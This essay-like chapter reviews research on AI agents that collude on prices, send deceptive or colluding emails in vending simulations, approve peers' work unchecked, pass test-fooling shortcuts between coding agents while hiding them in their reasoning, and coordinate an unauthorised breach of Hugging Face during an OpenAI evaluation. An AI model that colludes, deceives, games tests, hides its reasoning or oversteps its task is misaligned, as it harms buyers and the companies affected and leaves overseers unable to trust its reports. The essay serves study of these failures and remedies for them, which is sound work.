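In price-setting, sellers respond to each other. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) let simple learning programs set prices in a simulated market. Two firms sell similar products and choose their prices simultaneously each period. When a firm raises its price, some of its buyers switch to its rival and others buy nothing.

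In the standard version, a unit costs 1 to make. Firms that each maximise their profit for the current period charge about 1.47, which is the competitive equilibrium of a single round. A monopolist that owned both firms would charge about 1.92. The demand formula implies these profits per period:

| Prices | Firm 1 | Firm 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Both charge 1.47 | 0.223 | 0.223 |
| Both charge 1.92 | 0.337 | 0.337 |
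| Firm 1 cuts to 1.66, firm 2 stays at 1.92 | 0.412 | 0.201 |

Undercutting gives firm 1 a one-time gain of about 0.075. If firm 2 responds by charging the competitive price for one period and firm 1 does the same, firm 1 earns 0.114 less than it would have at the high price. One period of punishment therefore makes the cut unprofitable if firm 1 gives enough weight to future profit.

The programs used Q-learning. Each one keeps a table with a row for every combination of the two prices charged in the last period and a column for every price it could charge next. Each entry estimates the discounted profit that will follow from that choice. After every period, the program updates the one entry it has just used:

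new entry = (1 − α) × old entry + α × (profit + δ × highest entry in the next row)

Here α is the learning rate and δ is the discount factor. With α = 0.1, δ = 0.95, an old entry of 6.0, a profit of 0.34 and a highest next entry of 6.5, the new entry is 5.4 + 0.1 × 6.515, or about 6.05. The program usually charges the price with the highest entry but sometimes tries a random one. Each row records what both firms charged last time, so the program can learn to keep its price high after high prices and lower it after a price cut.

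Calvano and colleagues did not tell the programs to collude, and the programs could not communicate. A profit index shows how far they got:

Δ = (average profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

An average profit of 0.32 gives Δ = 0.097/0.114, or about 0.85. The programs typically settled on prices somewhat below the monopoly level but well above the competitive one. Collusion weakened as the number of firms increased, but it remained substantial with three or four.

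Collusion requires a scheme that punishes firms for cutting prices, so economists do not accept high prices alone as proof of it. To test for such a scheme, Calvano and colleagues forced a trained program to cut its price. The rival cut its price too, and after a limited phase of punishment both gradually returned to their earlier prices. By cooperating, the programs avoided the kind of equilibrium that left the harvesting agents worse off, but buyers paid higher prices as a result.

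### Punishment or poor exploration

High prices can also result from a failure to learn. Q-learning updates its estimate of a price's value only when the program tries that price. If a low price happens to do badly while the rival is experimenting, its estimate drops, and the program may hardly ever try it again. Both firms can then stay at high prices even though neither is ready to punish the other for undercutting. Calvano and colleagues point to a 2008 study by Waltman and Kaymak in which programs with no memory and no concern for the future restricted output even more than programs that could have punished each other.

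Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, found evidence for both explanations, in different markets. Their test copies a running market, forces one agent to deviate in the copy, and compares its rival's behaviour in the two versions. In a simulated trading market, where traders earn more if they all trade cautiously, Q-learners went 86 per cent of the way from competitive to cartel behaviour. But when one was made to trade more aggressively, the other did not react, and the deviating one earned more. The Q-learners had stopped placing aggressive orders because random noise had made those orders look worse than they were.

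The same test showed punishment in the pricing game of Calvano and colleagues. When one Q-learner cut its price, the other cut its own by 1.3 times as much in the next period, and the first learner lost money by deviating. The objection therefore fails for that game, but it may still hold for other markets where learning programs charge high prices.

Den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel (2026) raise a separate objection in *Artificial Collusion*, arguing that Q-learning reaches collusive equilibria too slowly to matter to a firm. Calvano and colleagues acknowledge that learning took hundreds of thousands of periods, although prices began to rise much earlier. At one price change a day, 100,000 periods would last about 274 years.

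### Language models as pricing agents

Language models avoid most of this delay because they are already trained. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, put two language-model agents in the same kind of market. The agents' instructions were to maximise long-term profit, with no mention of collusion or punishment. Each agent received the prices and its own sales, but it could not send messages and was not told that its rival was a computer. Prices and profits quickly rose above the competitive level.

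Small changes in the wording of the instructions affected prices and profits. One version repeated that the agent should focus on long-term profit, and profits came close to the monopoly level. Another mentioned that a lower price could increase sales, and prices were lower, though still above the competitive level. Agents given the first version wrote more about avoiding price wars. To test whether this reasoning affected prices, Fish and colleagues reset the simulation to an earlier point and replaced an agent's reasoning with a passage about avoiding price wars. The agent then charged substantially more.

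The evidence that these agents punish each other is weaker. Fish and colleagues found that an agent tended to charge less after its rival charged less. Tran and Yu point out that a firm interested only in current profit would also partly match a rival's price cut. They reproduced the pattern with an agent that was told to consider only the current period and so had no reason to punish its rival.

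Fish and colleagues report in their revised paper that their main results also hold for GPT-5.2. When Tran and Yu forced price cuts, GPT-5.2 punished them, matching a 10 per cent cut in full, whereas a firm maximising current profit would have matched about 37 per cent of it. But GPT-5.2 reached cartel-like prices in only two of eight sessions, and its average profit was not significantly above the competitive level. Tran and Yu's sessions were shorter than those of Fish and colleagues and used only one of the two sets of instructions, which may explain part of the difference in results.

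Tran and Yu also trained a small language model, Qwen3-0.6B, by reinforcement learning against different rivals, then paired it with a copy of itself.

| Rival during training | Price with a copy | Copy's response to a 10% cut |
|---|---|---|
| A copy of itself | Near competitive | None |
| A program that repeats the agent's last price | Twice the cost | None |
| A program that often undercuts the monopoly price | Twice the cost | Matches the cut |

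The last two pairs charged the same price and earned about 1.5 times the competitive profit, so nobody could have distinguished them by price and profit alone. But a price cut would have been profitable in the second pair and lost money in the third. The third result was fragile because the copies enforced high prices in only four of nine training runs. As in Hanabi, what the agents learned depended on the partner they trained with, even though the reward was always profit.

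### Whose goal the reward leaves out

If the designer's goal is the owner's profit, these pricing agents have done what the owner wanted and have not overfitted to a misspecified reward. The reward is incomplete only if the goal includes the buyers' interests or obedience to the law.

Competition law typically targets agreements between firms, so programs that learn to charge high prices without communicating may harm buyers without clearly breaking the law. Fish and colleagues quote a US Justice Department official, Daniel Glad, who warned firms that "'The model did it' is not compliance", but his warning does not settle whether the high prices themselves are illegal.

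A false sales pitch is different, because US law prohibits deceptive practices in commerce. The owner may have to pay fines or refunds, so a reward based on immediate sales can harm the owner as well as the customer.

An owner could subtract expected fines from the reward, but this deters collusion only if the fines are large enough. In the pricing example, collusion earns each firm an extra 0.114 per period. If the authorities had a 1 per cent chance of detecting it in any period, the fine would have to exceed 11.4, or about 51 periods of competitive profit. The agent could also raise this reward by making collusion harder to detect.

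The election results are harder to classify because populist language need not be false or illegal, and a candidate may want exactly the statement that wins the most votes. El and Zou count populist language as a harm because it oversimplifies issues, erodes trust in institutions and divides people. Others could reasonably disagree, as they could about the political cost of early restrictions in the epidemic simulator.

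### A year of running vending machines

Recent tests give language models more time and let them communicate with each other. In Vending-Bench Arena, run by the testing company Andon Labs, typically four agents manage competing vending machines at one location for a simulated year. Each agent starts with \$500, pays \$2 a day, buys stock, sets prices and can email the others. The benchmark scores each agent on its own profit, and the instructions neither encourage nor forbid collusion.

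In *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce*, Li, Acquisti and colleagues (2026) analysed 2,583 emails from 20 of these simulations, which involved 13 models. A language model classified each email, and a program checked factual claims against the simulator's records. Li and colleagues labelled 12.6 per cent of the emails as misaligned, meaning they contained a false claim, manipulation, a threat or an attempt to collude by coordinating retail prices or dividing the market. About a fifth of these, some 68 emails, involved collusion. In one, Claude Opus 4.6 proposed to Gemini 3 Pro that they charge \$2.50 for standard items and \$3.00 for water.

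About 65 per cent of the misaligned emails contained false claims, many of which may have been mistakes. Li and colleagues could read a summary of the sender's reasoning for 131 of these emails, and none of the summaries showed an explicit intention to deceive. Where the reasoning did confirm misaligned intent, that intent was mostly to collude.

Agents were more likely to send a misaligned email after receiving one from the same competitor. The odds of sending one fell by about 10 per cent every 30 days, which would leave them at roughly a quarter of their initial level by the end of the year. Li and colleagues had expected such emails to become more common over that time. More capable models did not send them more often. When checked against 50 emails labelled by one of the researchers, the classification missed some that the researcher considered misaligned.

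This study counts an email proposing a price floor as collusion even if nobody keeps to the floor, and in later simulations agents often ignored it. According to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol suggested a minimum price and soon sold below it. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that Claude Opus 5 broke 11 truces, compared with two for GPT and one for Kimi. Buyers gain when a cartel breaks down, so counting proposals probably overstates buyers' losses. A better measure would compare the prices buyers paid with prices in simulations where the agents could not email each other.

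Newer models have not shown a steady trend. In Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench*, Claude Opus 4.8 fixed prices less often than earlier Claude models and no longer used their other deceptive practices. Andon Labs' later *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reported that Claude Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs of the company's internal business simulations.

It is unclear how far this behaviour would carry over to real businesses. In one run, Opus 4.8 reasoned that the simulation allowed price coordination, so it may have treated collusion as a legitimate move in a game. Opus 5 recognised that price-fixing could violate the Sherman Act, the main US law against cartels, but later moved towards similar schemes anyway. The vending tests also instructed the models to pursue profit rather than rewarding them for it in training, so they show how models pursue a stated objective but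 not what further training on it would do.

### Reducing collusion

The easiest remedy is to change the instructions. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, found that telling pricing agents not to collude lowered prices, as did making the agents short-sighted. Pairing models of different sizes did not help, because the larger model could set a high price and the smaller one could follow it. But an instruction can fail if the reward favors breaking it, as happened with El and Zou's models, which were told to stay faithful to their sources.

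In *PROVE*, Luo, Fu and colleagues (2026) changed the training reward instead. They use "collusion" for two agents that approve each other's work without checking it, in a setting that is not a market. In each of ten episodes, both agents complete a task and then accept or reject the other's result. The rule is to accept only after receiving the complete work log, but the log is too long to send. After each verdict, the agents learn whether it was right. Since the work is correct about 87 per cent of the time, an agent that follows the rule must reject and is usually told that it was wrong. Accepting blindly earns an average of 8.7 points per verdict, while rejecting earns 1.3.

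Penalising the acceptance of bad work is a natural patch, but the penalty has to grow as the agents improve. Suppose a correct verdict earns 1, a wrong one costs 1, and accepting bad work costs an extra λ. If the other agent is right with probability p, following the rule pays only when

λ > (4p − 2)/(1 − p).

At p = 0.87 the penalty must exceed about 11, and at p = 0.98 it must exceed 96.

Luo and colleagues instead rewarded agents for relying on evidence. Without the log, agents received 0 for rejecting work and −1 for accepting it, whether or not the work was correct. With the log, they received 1 for a correct verdict and −1 for a wrong one. This training reduced mutual approval without evidence from 65.0 to 1.0 per cent of episodes, with no detectable change in the agents' success at their own tasks. The trained agents still accepted work when the log arrived, so they had not learned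 to reject everything.

The method needs a rule that a program can check, which Luo and colleagues had because they could search the messages for the log. A program might check a ban on emails that propose prices in a similar way. Silent collusion would be harder to police, because an agent may charge a high price for legitimate reasons. Tran and Yu's forced price cuts can reveal whether a rival would punish a competitor, but they require a copy of the market.

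## Coding agents that share work: a shortcut that spreads

The agents that Luo and colleagues studied approved each other's work without checking it. Coding agents also reuse each other's work. One may write a plan, another may turn it into a program, and a third may revise or review the program. Developers often reward such agents when automated tests pass, as a proxy for solving the task. If one agent learns to make the tests pass without solving the task, others may copy the method from its code or plans, even if their own training never rewarded it.

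Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, measured how often this happens. (The lead author is not the Hu of the Hanabi experiments.) They trained small models against a flawed test program and then let other models read what the small ones wrote. Some much stronger models copied the shortcut in most of their submissions, while others almost never did.

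### Two evaluators and a three-part test

Each task is a programming-competition problem with up to ten test cases. The agent submits a main program and can add extra files. The ordinary evaluator runs the tests alongside the submitted code, so a submission can interfere with them. Hu and colleagues call this evaluator leaky. They studied three known shortcuts, each a piece of code that makes the tests report a pass without solving the task.

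Their strict evaluator runs the program separately on the same inputs and compares the answers itself, which blocks all three shortcuts. The researchers used it only for checking, never for reward. They counted a submission as a confirmed hack if it met three conditions:

- it contained the code of a known shortcut
- the leaky evaluator passed it
- the strict evaluator failed it.

Each condition is needed because a correct program may contain a shortcut it doesn't need, and the strict evaluator may fail a program without a shortcut for an unrelated reason. The researchers read 400 confirmed cases and agreed with the label every time.

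That check shows that false alarms are rare, but it doesn't measure how many hacks the test misses. The test misses at least one kind, programs that store the expected answers, because both evaluators use the same inputs and such programs pass both. Some of the trained models wrote programs like that. The strict evaluator is therefore a better proxy than the leaky one, but it is still imperfect.

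### Training the source agents

A source agent is one that has learned a shortcut and may pass it on. Hu and colleagues trained four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters on 1,461 hard problems. The reward was

4 × (leaky pass) × (complete reasoning section) + (format score),

where the first two terms are 0 or 1 and the format score runs from 0 to 1. A well-formatted answer earned 5 if the leaky evaluator passed it and 1 if not. A genuine solution and a working shortcut earned the same, and the shortcut was much easier to write.

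The models needed information about the shortcuts before training could reinforce them. In one set of runs, the prompt described the shortcuts. In the other, the models first trained on about 47,000 synthetic documents about test environments, which described the shortcuts as misaligned behaviour, and then on ordinary conversations that did not mention them. The prompt in the later reinforcement learning did not mention the shortcuts either, but all four models still learned to use them.

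The models' written reasoning did not reliably reveal the shortcut. Among confirmed hacks in the document-trained runs, the reasoning hid or disguised the shortcut in about 30 per cent of cases for two Qwen models and in nearly all cases for Llama and Gemma. Another language model made these judgements, and it agreed with a person on 93 per cent of 150 cases from one of the Qwen models.

The researchers chose two of the document-trained models, Qwen2.5-Coder-14B and Gemma-3-12B, as sources. The Qwen source usually put its shortcut in a file that resembled ordinary test set-up, while the Gemma source usually submitted a bare command with no visible connection to the problem.

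Control models that had only the documents, or only the reinforcement learning, hardly spread the shortcut. In most comparisons, no target model produced a confirmed hack, and the highest rate was 2.1 per cent. The controls rarely passed the leaky evaluator, so the researchers gave them extra attempts to produce enough examples.

In another control, the researchers told ordinary copies of the two models to use the shortcut and encourage others to adopt it. The Qwen copy rarely produced a working shortcut, and its shortcut spread little. The Gemma copy produced working shortcuts about as often as the trained Gemma source and spread them about as widely. For the Gemma shortcut, at least, training led the source to produce working versions without being told to, but did not make it more persuasive.

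### How the shortcut reaches other agents

Hu and colleagues tested 14 target models, none of which had learned the shortcuts in the researchers' training. The targets did not train during the experiments either, so they could only pick up a shortcut from what they read. It could reach them in four ways:

- **Example code:** the target reads 3, 5 or 10 of the source's submissions for other problems, labelled as having passed the tests. It then makes one attempt at a new problem.
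- **Feedback:** the target also reads example code, but after a failed attempt it sees the test output and can revise its program, for up to eight rounds.
- **Shared memory:** source and target solve the same 12 problems in turn, and the target can read both agents' earlier submissions and results.
- **Plans:** the source writes a plan in ordinary language, and the target turns it into code.

The table gives the percentage of confirmed hacks with the Qwen source.

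| Target | 3 examples | 10 examples | Feedback after failure, 3 examples | Shared memory | Plan, one attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 51.5 | 84.9 | 26.6 | 28.7 | 6.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 69.1 | 76.5 | 66.7 | 14.0 | 13.3 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 15.1 | 17.4 | 48.4 | 11.1 | 0.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.8 | 3.8 | 12.8 | 0.4 | 10.2 |
| Qwen3-235B | 9.2 | 40.9 | 5.0 | 16.0 | 10.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.1 | 0.0 | 16.0 |
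| GPT-5.5 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 14.5 | 0.0 | not tested |

After reading example code containing the Qwen shortcut, Opus 4.7 copied it in 52 to 85 per cent of its submissions and GPT-5.5 in under 1 per cent. Most of the models that copied readily were less affected by the Gemma shortcut, which Opus 4.7 copied in 15 to 19 per cent of submissions. Hu and colleagues think the Qwen shortcut spread more because it looked like something a programmer might reuse.

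GPT-5.5 was less resistant after it had failed. With 3 examples from the Qwen source, it produced at least one hack in 14.5 per cent of the episodes that reached the feedback stage. With 10 examples, it did so in 24.9 per cent. These figures are uncertain because they varied by nine or ten percentage points between runs, and they cover only the problems that GPT-5.5 failed at first, not all problems. A test that stopped at the first attempt would still have missed this behaviour.

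The same counting rule explains why Opus 4.7 appears to do better with feedback. When it copied the shortcut right away, it passed, so the episode was not counted in the feedback figures.

The Llama model probably ignored the shortcut in example code because it failed to notice how the shortcut worked. It used the shortcut on 16 per cent of problems when a plan described it, and on 40.9 per cent when the planner could revise its plan after each failure, so it could evidently write the shortcut and was sometimes willing to. Lack of ability is a less likely explanation for GPT-5.5's low rate, because GPT-5.5 is a much more capable programmer.

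The Qwen source had learned the shortcut while writing code, but the behaviour also carried over to planning, which the source had never been trained to do. About 72 per cent of its plans included instructions for the coder to cheat. When an ordinary Qwen model wrote the plans, no target produced hacks on more than 1 per cent of problems.

### When a shortcut grows or dies out

The researchers also removed the source to see whether the shortcut would persist. They built chains of six coders, all copies of one target model. The first read the source's passing submissions, and each later coder read passing submissions from the coder before it, with no hacks filtered out.

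On the full set of 163 test problems, genuine solutions generally diluted the hacks, so the researchers also ran chains on problems that the target, working alone, solved in at most four of eight attempts. The shortcut persisted in several chains on these harder problems, and it became much more common in chains of Gemini 3.1 Pro that began with the Gemma source.

The code also changed along those chains. Later coders placed the shortcut inside otherwise normal programs and more often added comments justifying it. A language model rated these comments as increasingly persuasive. When the researchers used the sixth coder as a new source, Qwen3-235B copied its shortcut in 87.1 per cent of submissions after 10 examples, compared with 15.6 per cent for the original Gemma source. Selection may be part of the reason, as it was with the invented details in El and Zou's sales pitches, because versions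 the next coder accepts are more likely to survive.

Hu and colleagues explain growth and decline with a propagation factor, which works like the reproduction number of an infectious disease. Suppose a small share x of one coder's passing submissions are hacks. The next coder reads k of those submissions, so the chance that one is a hack is about kx. Let θ (theta) be the probability that a coder who has seen one hack submits a hack that passes. Let u be the probability that a coder who has seen no hacks submits a program that passes. The share of hacks among the next coder's passing submissions is then about kxθ/u, or Rx, where

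R = kθ/u.

A rare shortcut spreads if R is above 1 and dies out if R is below 1. With k = 5 and θ = 0.1:

| Honest success rate u | R | Share of hacks at the start | Share after four steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 5 × 0.1 / 0.4 = 1.25 | 2% | 4.9% |
| 0.8 | 5 × 0.1 / 0.8 = 0.625 | 2% | 0.3% |

The coder's tendency to copy the shortcut is the same in both rows. The shortcut spreads in one and disappears in the other because the more successful coder leaves more honest programs for its successor to read. Reading fewer examples also helps. At u = 0.4, cutting k from 5 to 2 lowers R to 0.5 if θ stays the same.

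The formula assumes that coders draw their examples at random, respond the same way at every step and never invent the shortcut themselves. It also applies only while hacks are rare. Even if R is below 1, a large initial share of hacks can grow, because a coder who sees four hacks among five examples may be far more likely to copy them than one who sees a single hack.

Hu and colleagues estimated R for two Gemini models. For Gemini 3.1 Pro on hard problems, R was 3.40 (95 per cent confidence interval 1.44 to 6.34) when the hacked example contained a comment justifying the hack. In these chains, the hacks became more common as the comments spread. Without such a comment, R was below 1. R was also below 1 in the other cases they tested, and the hacks declined.

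They then tested the formula by adding genuine solutions to the pool of candidate examples. If a candidate comes from this extra supply with probability π (pi), the factor becomes

R = (1 − π)kθ / ((1 − π)u + π).

In the example with u = 0.4, R falls to 1 when π is about 0.09. Gemini 3.1 Pro needed a much higher π, which the researchers estimated at 0.53, because it readily copied justified hacks. In their chains, hacks increased when there were no extra solutions, persisted at π = 0.36, and declined at 0.53 and 0.69. There were only three chains at each level, but the shift from growth to decline occurred at roughly the π calculated from the formula.

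### Who gets the task and whose answer survives

A shortcut can affect a team even if no other agent adopts it. In another experiment, a language model orchestrator assigned each problem to one of four coders. Three were ordinary models, and the fourth was a source agent. The orchestrator's instructions were to get problems solved correctly at low cost. It could see each coder's earlier submissions, cost, size and record with the leaky evaluator.

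Several orchestrators chose the source more often than they chose an ordinary version of the same model with the same stated size and cost. The preference also appeared when the researchers removed this information, so low cost alone does not explain it. The source's false passes made it look reliable, and the additional assignments gave it more chances to put hacked code where others could read it.

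The researchers also had four coders solve each problem separately and asked another model, the aggregator, to write the team's final answer. The aggregator received all four programs and the leaky evaluator's verdict on each. The analysis covered problems the source had passed.

| Aggregator | Qwen source, no other coder passed | Gemma source, no other coder passed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 23.1% | 42.7% |
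| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 34.5% | 12.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.0% | 2.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 2.1% |

The figures are the share of final answers that were confirmed hacks. When at least one ordinary coder had also passed, that share was below 1 per cent for every aggregator. As in the chains, honest work displaced the shortcut when there was enough of it, but there was too little on hard problems.

### Reviewing the code

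Coders were asked to check, before each submission, whether their program solved the problem or merely fooled the tests, and to rewrite it if necessary. This reduced the number of hacks from every coder working from the Qwen source's plans, but most coders still produced some.

This remedy relies on a model to judge its own conduct, which can be harder than judging the same act in general. One 7-billion-parameter Qwen model had trained with a prompt that called shortcuts a sign of a misaligned AI. It still identified the shortcuts as reward hacks when asked about them in the abstract, but when asked about its own code, it often claimed that the shortcut prevented reward hacking.

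A separate verifier, which accepts or rejects each program, avoids that problem. The verifiers blocked most hacks, but most verifiers accepted more hacks when they also saw that the automated tests had passed. A verifier is meant to catch errors in the test result, so treating that result as evidence of good work partly defeats its purpose.

When the coder and planner had to try again after a rejection, every verifier reduced the number of hacks in the final answers, and several brought it to zero or nearly zero. But even these verifiers rejected some genuine solutions. Suppose 60 of 100 passing programs are genuine and 40 are hacks. A verifier that accepts 80 per cent of the genuine programs and 5 per cent of the hacks releases 48 genuine programs and 2 hacks. It blocks 38 hacks but also 12 genuine programs, which may be worthwhile for banking software but not for a quick prototype.

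False rejections also affect how far a shortcut spreads. If a verifier accepts a fraction a of the hacks and a fraction b of the other passing programs, the propagation factor becomes R × a/b. With R = 1.25, the shortcut declines only if a/b is below 0.8. A verifier that rejects half of each group leaves the factor unchanged.

Hu and colleagues recommend treating code, plans and memories from other agents as untrusted, and checking final programs with an evaluator that doesn't share the flaws of the one used for reward. Their strict evaluator would have stopped all three shortcuts at the source, which limits how far the results apply to real teams. The researchers deliberately left the reward evaluator exposed and taught the source agents about its flaws, and the persistent chains came from problems selected for being hard. The experiments show that a learned shortcut can spread between agents,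 but they don't measure how often this happens in ordinary software development, where the flaw may be absent or unknown.

### Permission to take shortcuts

Hu and colleagues took the shortcuts and several of their training prompts from earlier work on single agents. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025) found that a model that had learned to cheat on coding tasks also misbehaved in other settings, for instance by attempting sabotage. One of their remedies was inoculation prompting, in which the training prompt presents reward hacking as acceptable. The model still learned to cheat on the tasks, but the misbehaviour elsewhere largely disappeared.

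The usual explanation is that the prompt changes what the model learns from a successful hack. If the prompt forbids shortcuts but the reward favors them, training also reinforces disobedience. If the prompt permits shortcuts, the model can take them without disobeying, so there is less reason for the habit to extend to other tasks.

In Hu and colleagues' training runs, the prompt could also affect how openly a model described its shortcuts. Their 14-billion-parameter Qwen model openly described the shortcut in its reasoning in 98 per cent of confirmed hacks when the prompt invited shortcuts, but hid it in 97 per cent when the prompt forbade them. Gemma still described the shortcut in 89 per cent of cases when the prompt forbade it. Forbidding shortcuts delayed them and made them somewhat less common, but did not prevent them in any of the four models.

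Inoculation prompting has a weakness in teams of agents, because an inoculated agent still writes hacked code that other agents can copy. Hu and colleagues took their source agents from runs in which the prompt did not mention shortcuts, so the study does not show whether inoculated agents would spread shortcuts less.

### Dividing the reward from a weak grader

Those source agents trained alone and joined a team later. In *Strong Sub-Agents in a Monitored “Private” Channel Under a Weak RL Supervisor*, a Stanford student project, Park trained a whole team on a flawed reward and varied how its members shared the credit. Three 8-billion-parameter agents discussed a programming problem and submitted code. A weaker 3-billion-parameter model read the discussion and the code, but no test results, and gave a score from 0 to 1 that served as the reward. Real tests measured whether the code worked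 but did not affect training.

The first rule gave every agent the team's score. Under the second, the grader scored each agent separately. The third, counterfactual credit, replaced one agent's contribution with a newly generated one and credited the agent with the change in the team's score. It is related to the difference rewards used in the harvesting games. The table shows the results on 50 new problems, averaged over five training runs, with standard errors.

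| Training | Share that passed real tests | Grader's score | Overpayment |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent alone | 0.42 ± 0.11 | 0.58 ± 0.12 | 0.16 ± 0.08 |
| Team score for all | 0.50 ± 0.06 | 0.75 ± 0.02 | 0.25 ± 0.07 |
| Separate grades | 0.48 ± 0.03 | 0.73 ± 0.01 | 0.25 ± 0.02 |
| Counterfactual credit | 0.60 ± 0.03 | 0.63 ± 0.03 | 0.03 ± 0.05 |

With counterfactual credit, the grader's average score nearly matched the share of programs that worked. Under the other two team rules, the grader gave higher scores to teams that solved fewer problems. It often praised the discussion or presentation of code that failed every test.

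This result is surprising, since better credit assignment could equally have helped the team exploit the grader. One possible explanation is that a well-presented discussion earns nearly the same score when one agent's part changes, so the subtraction removes most of the credit for presentation. Another is that the counterfactual rule optimised the grader's score less strongly, which would fit its lower average. Park did not separate these explanations. The difference in overpayment between counterfactual credit and the shared team score is about 2.6 standard errors, but the difference in working programs is only about 1.5. Park also tested only one pair of models, on short programming problems.

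### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In the test, called ExploitGym, each agent had to attack a program through a specified weakness and retrieve a piece of data as proof. OpenAI says that the agents had reduced safeguards and that an internal research model was mainly responsible.

According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated found a shared message board. They sent it more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack. Many had tasks that they didn't know were impossible, so they looked for ways to fool the scoring program. They expected it to check how they had obtained the data. As METR understands it, OpenAI ran no such check, and the agents could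 have passed with an answer they already had.

Fortune (2026) reported in July that the agents were looking for answers to the test. METR later concluded that they seemed mainly to want to learn how the scoring program worked. Of 100 agents that joined at the peak, about 60 had this as their main motive, and about 30 were looking for solutions or records of other agents' attempts. This finding is tentative because AI agents did the classification, METR did not check it in detail, and the two motives were often hard to tell apart. The evidence that the agents knew the attack was outside their task is stronger, because they often wrote so in their reasoning.

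Hugging Face cut off the agents' access on 13 July. OpenAI deactivated the research model, gave METR about 1,300 transcripts and published a technical report. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), that report says the company missed several warnings and failed to act on them. OpenAI dates the first unexpected communication between agents to May.

The incident shows that agents can exchange ways of cheating a test, and even risk their own scores to help others cheat, without researchers planting a source of the cheats. We cannot conclude from it that a misspecified training reward caused this, because the attack took place during an evaluation and METR's investigation did not cover how the behaviour arose in training. One researcher told METR that the agents had trained to collaborate in certain cases, which could explain why they followed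 each other's requests. Testing that explanation would require comparing agents with and without such training on the same impossible tasks.
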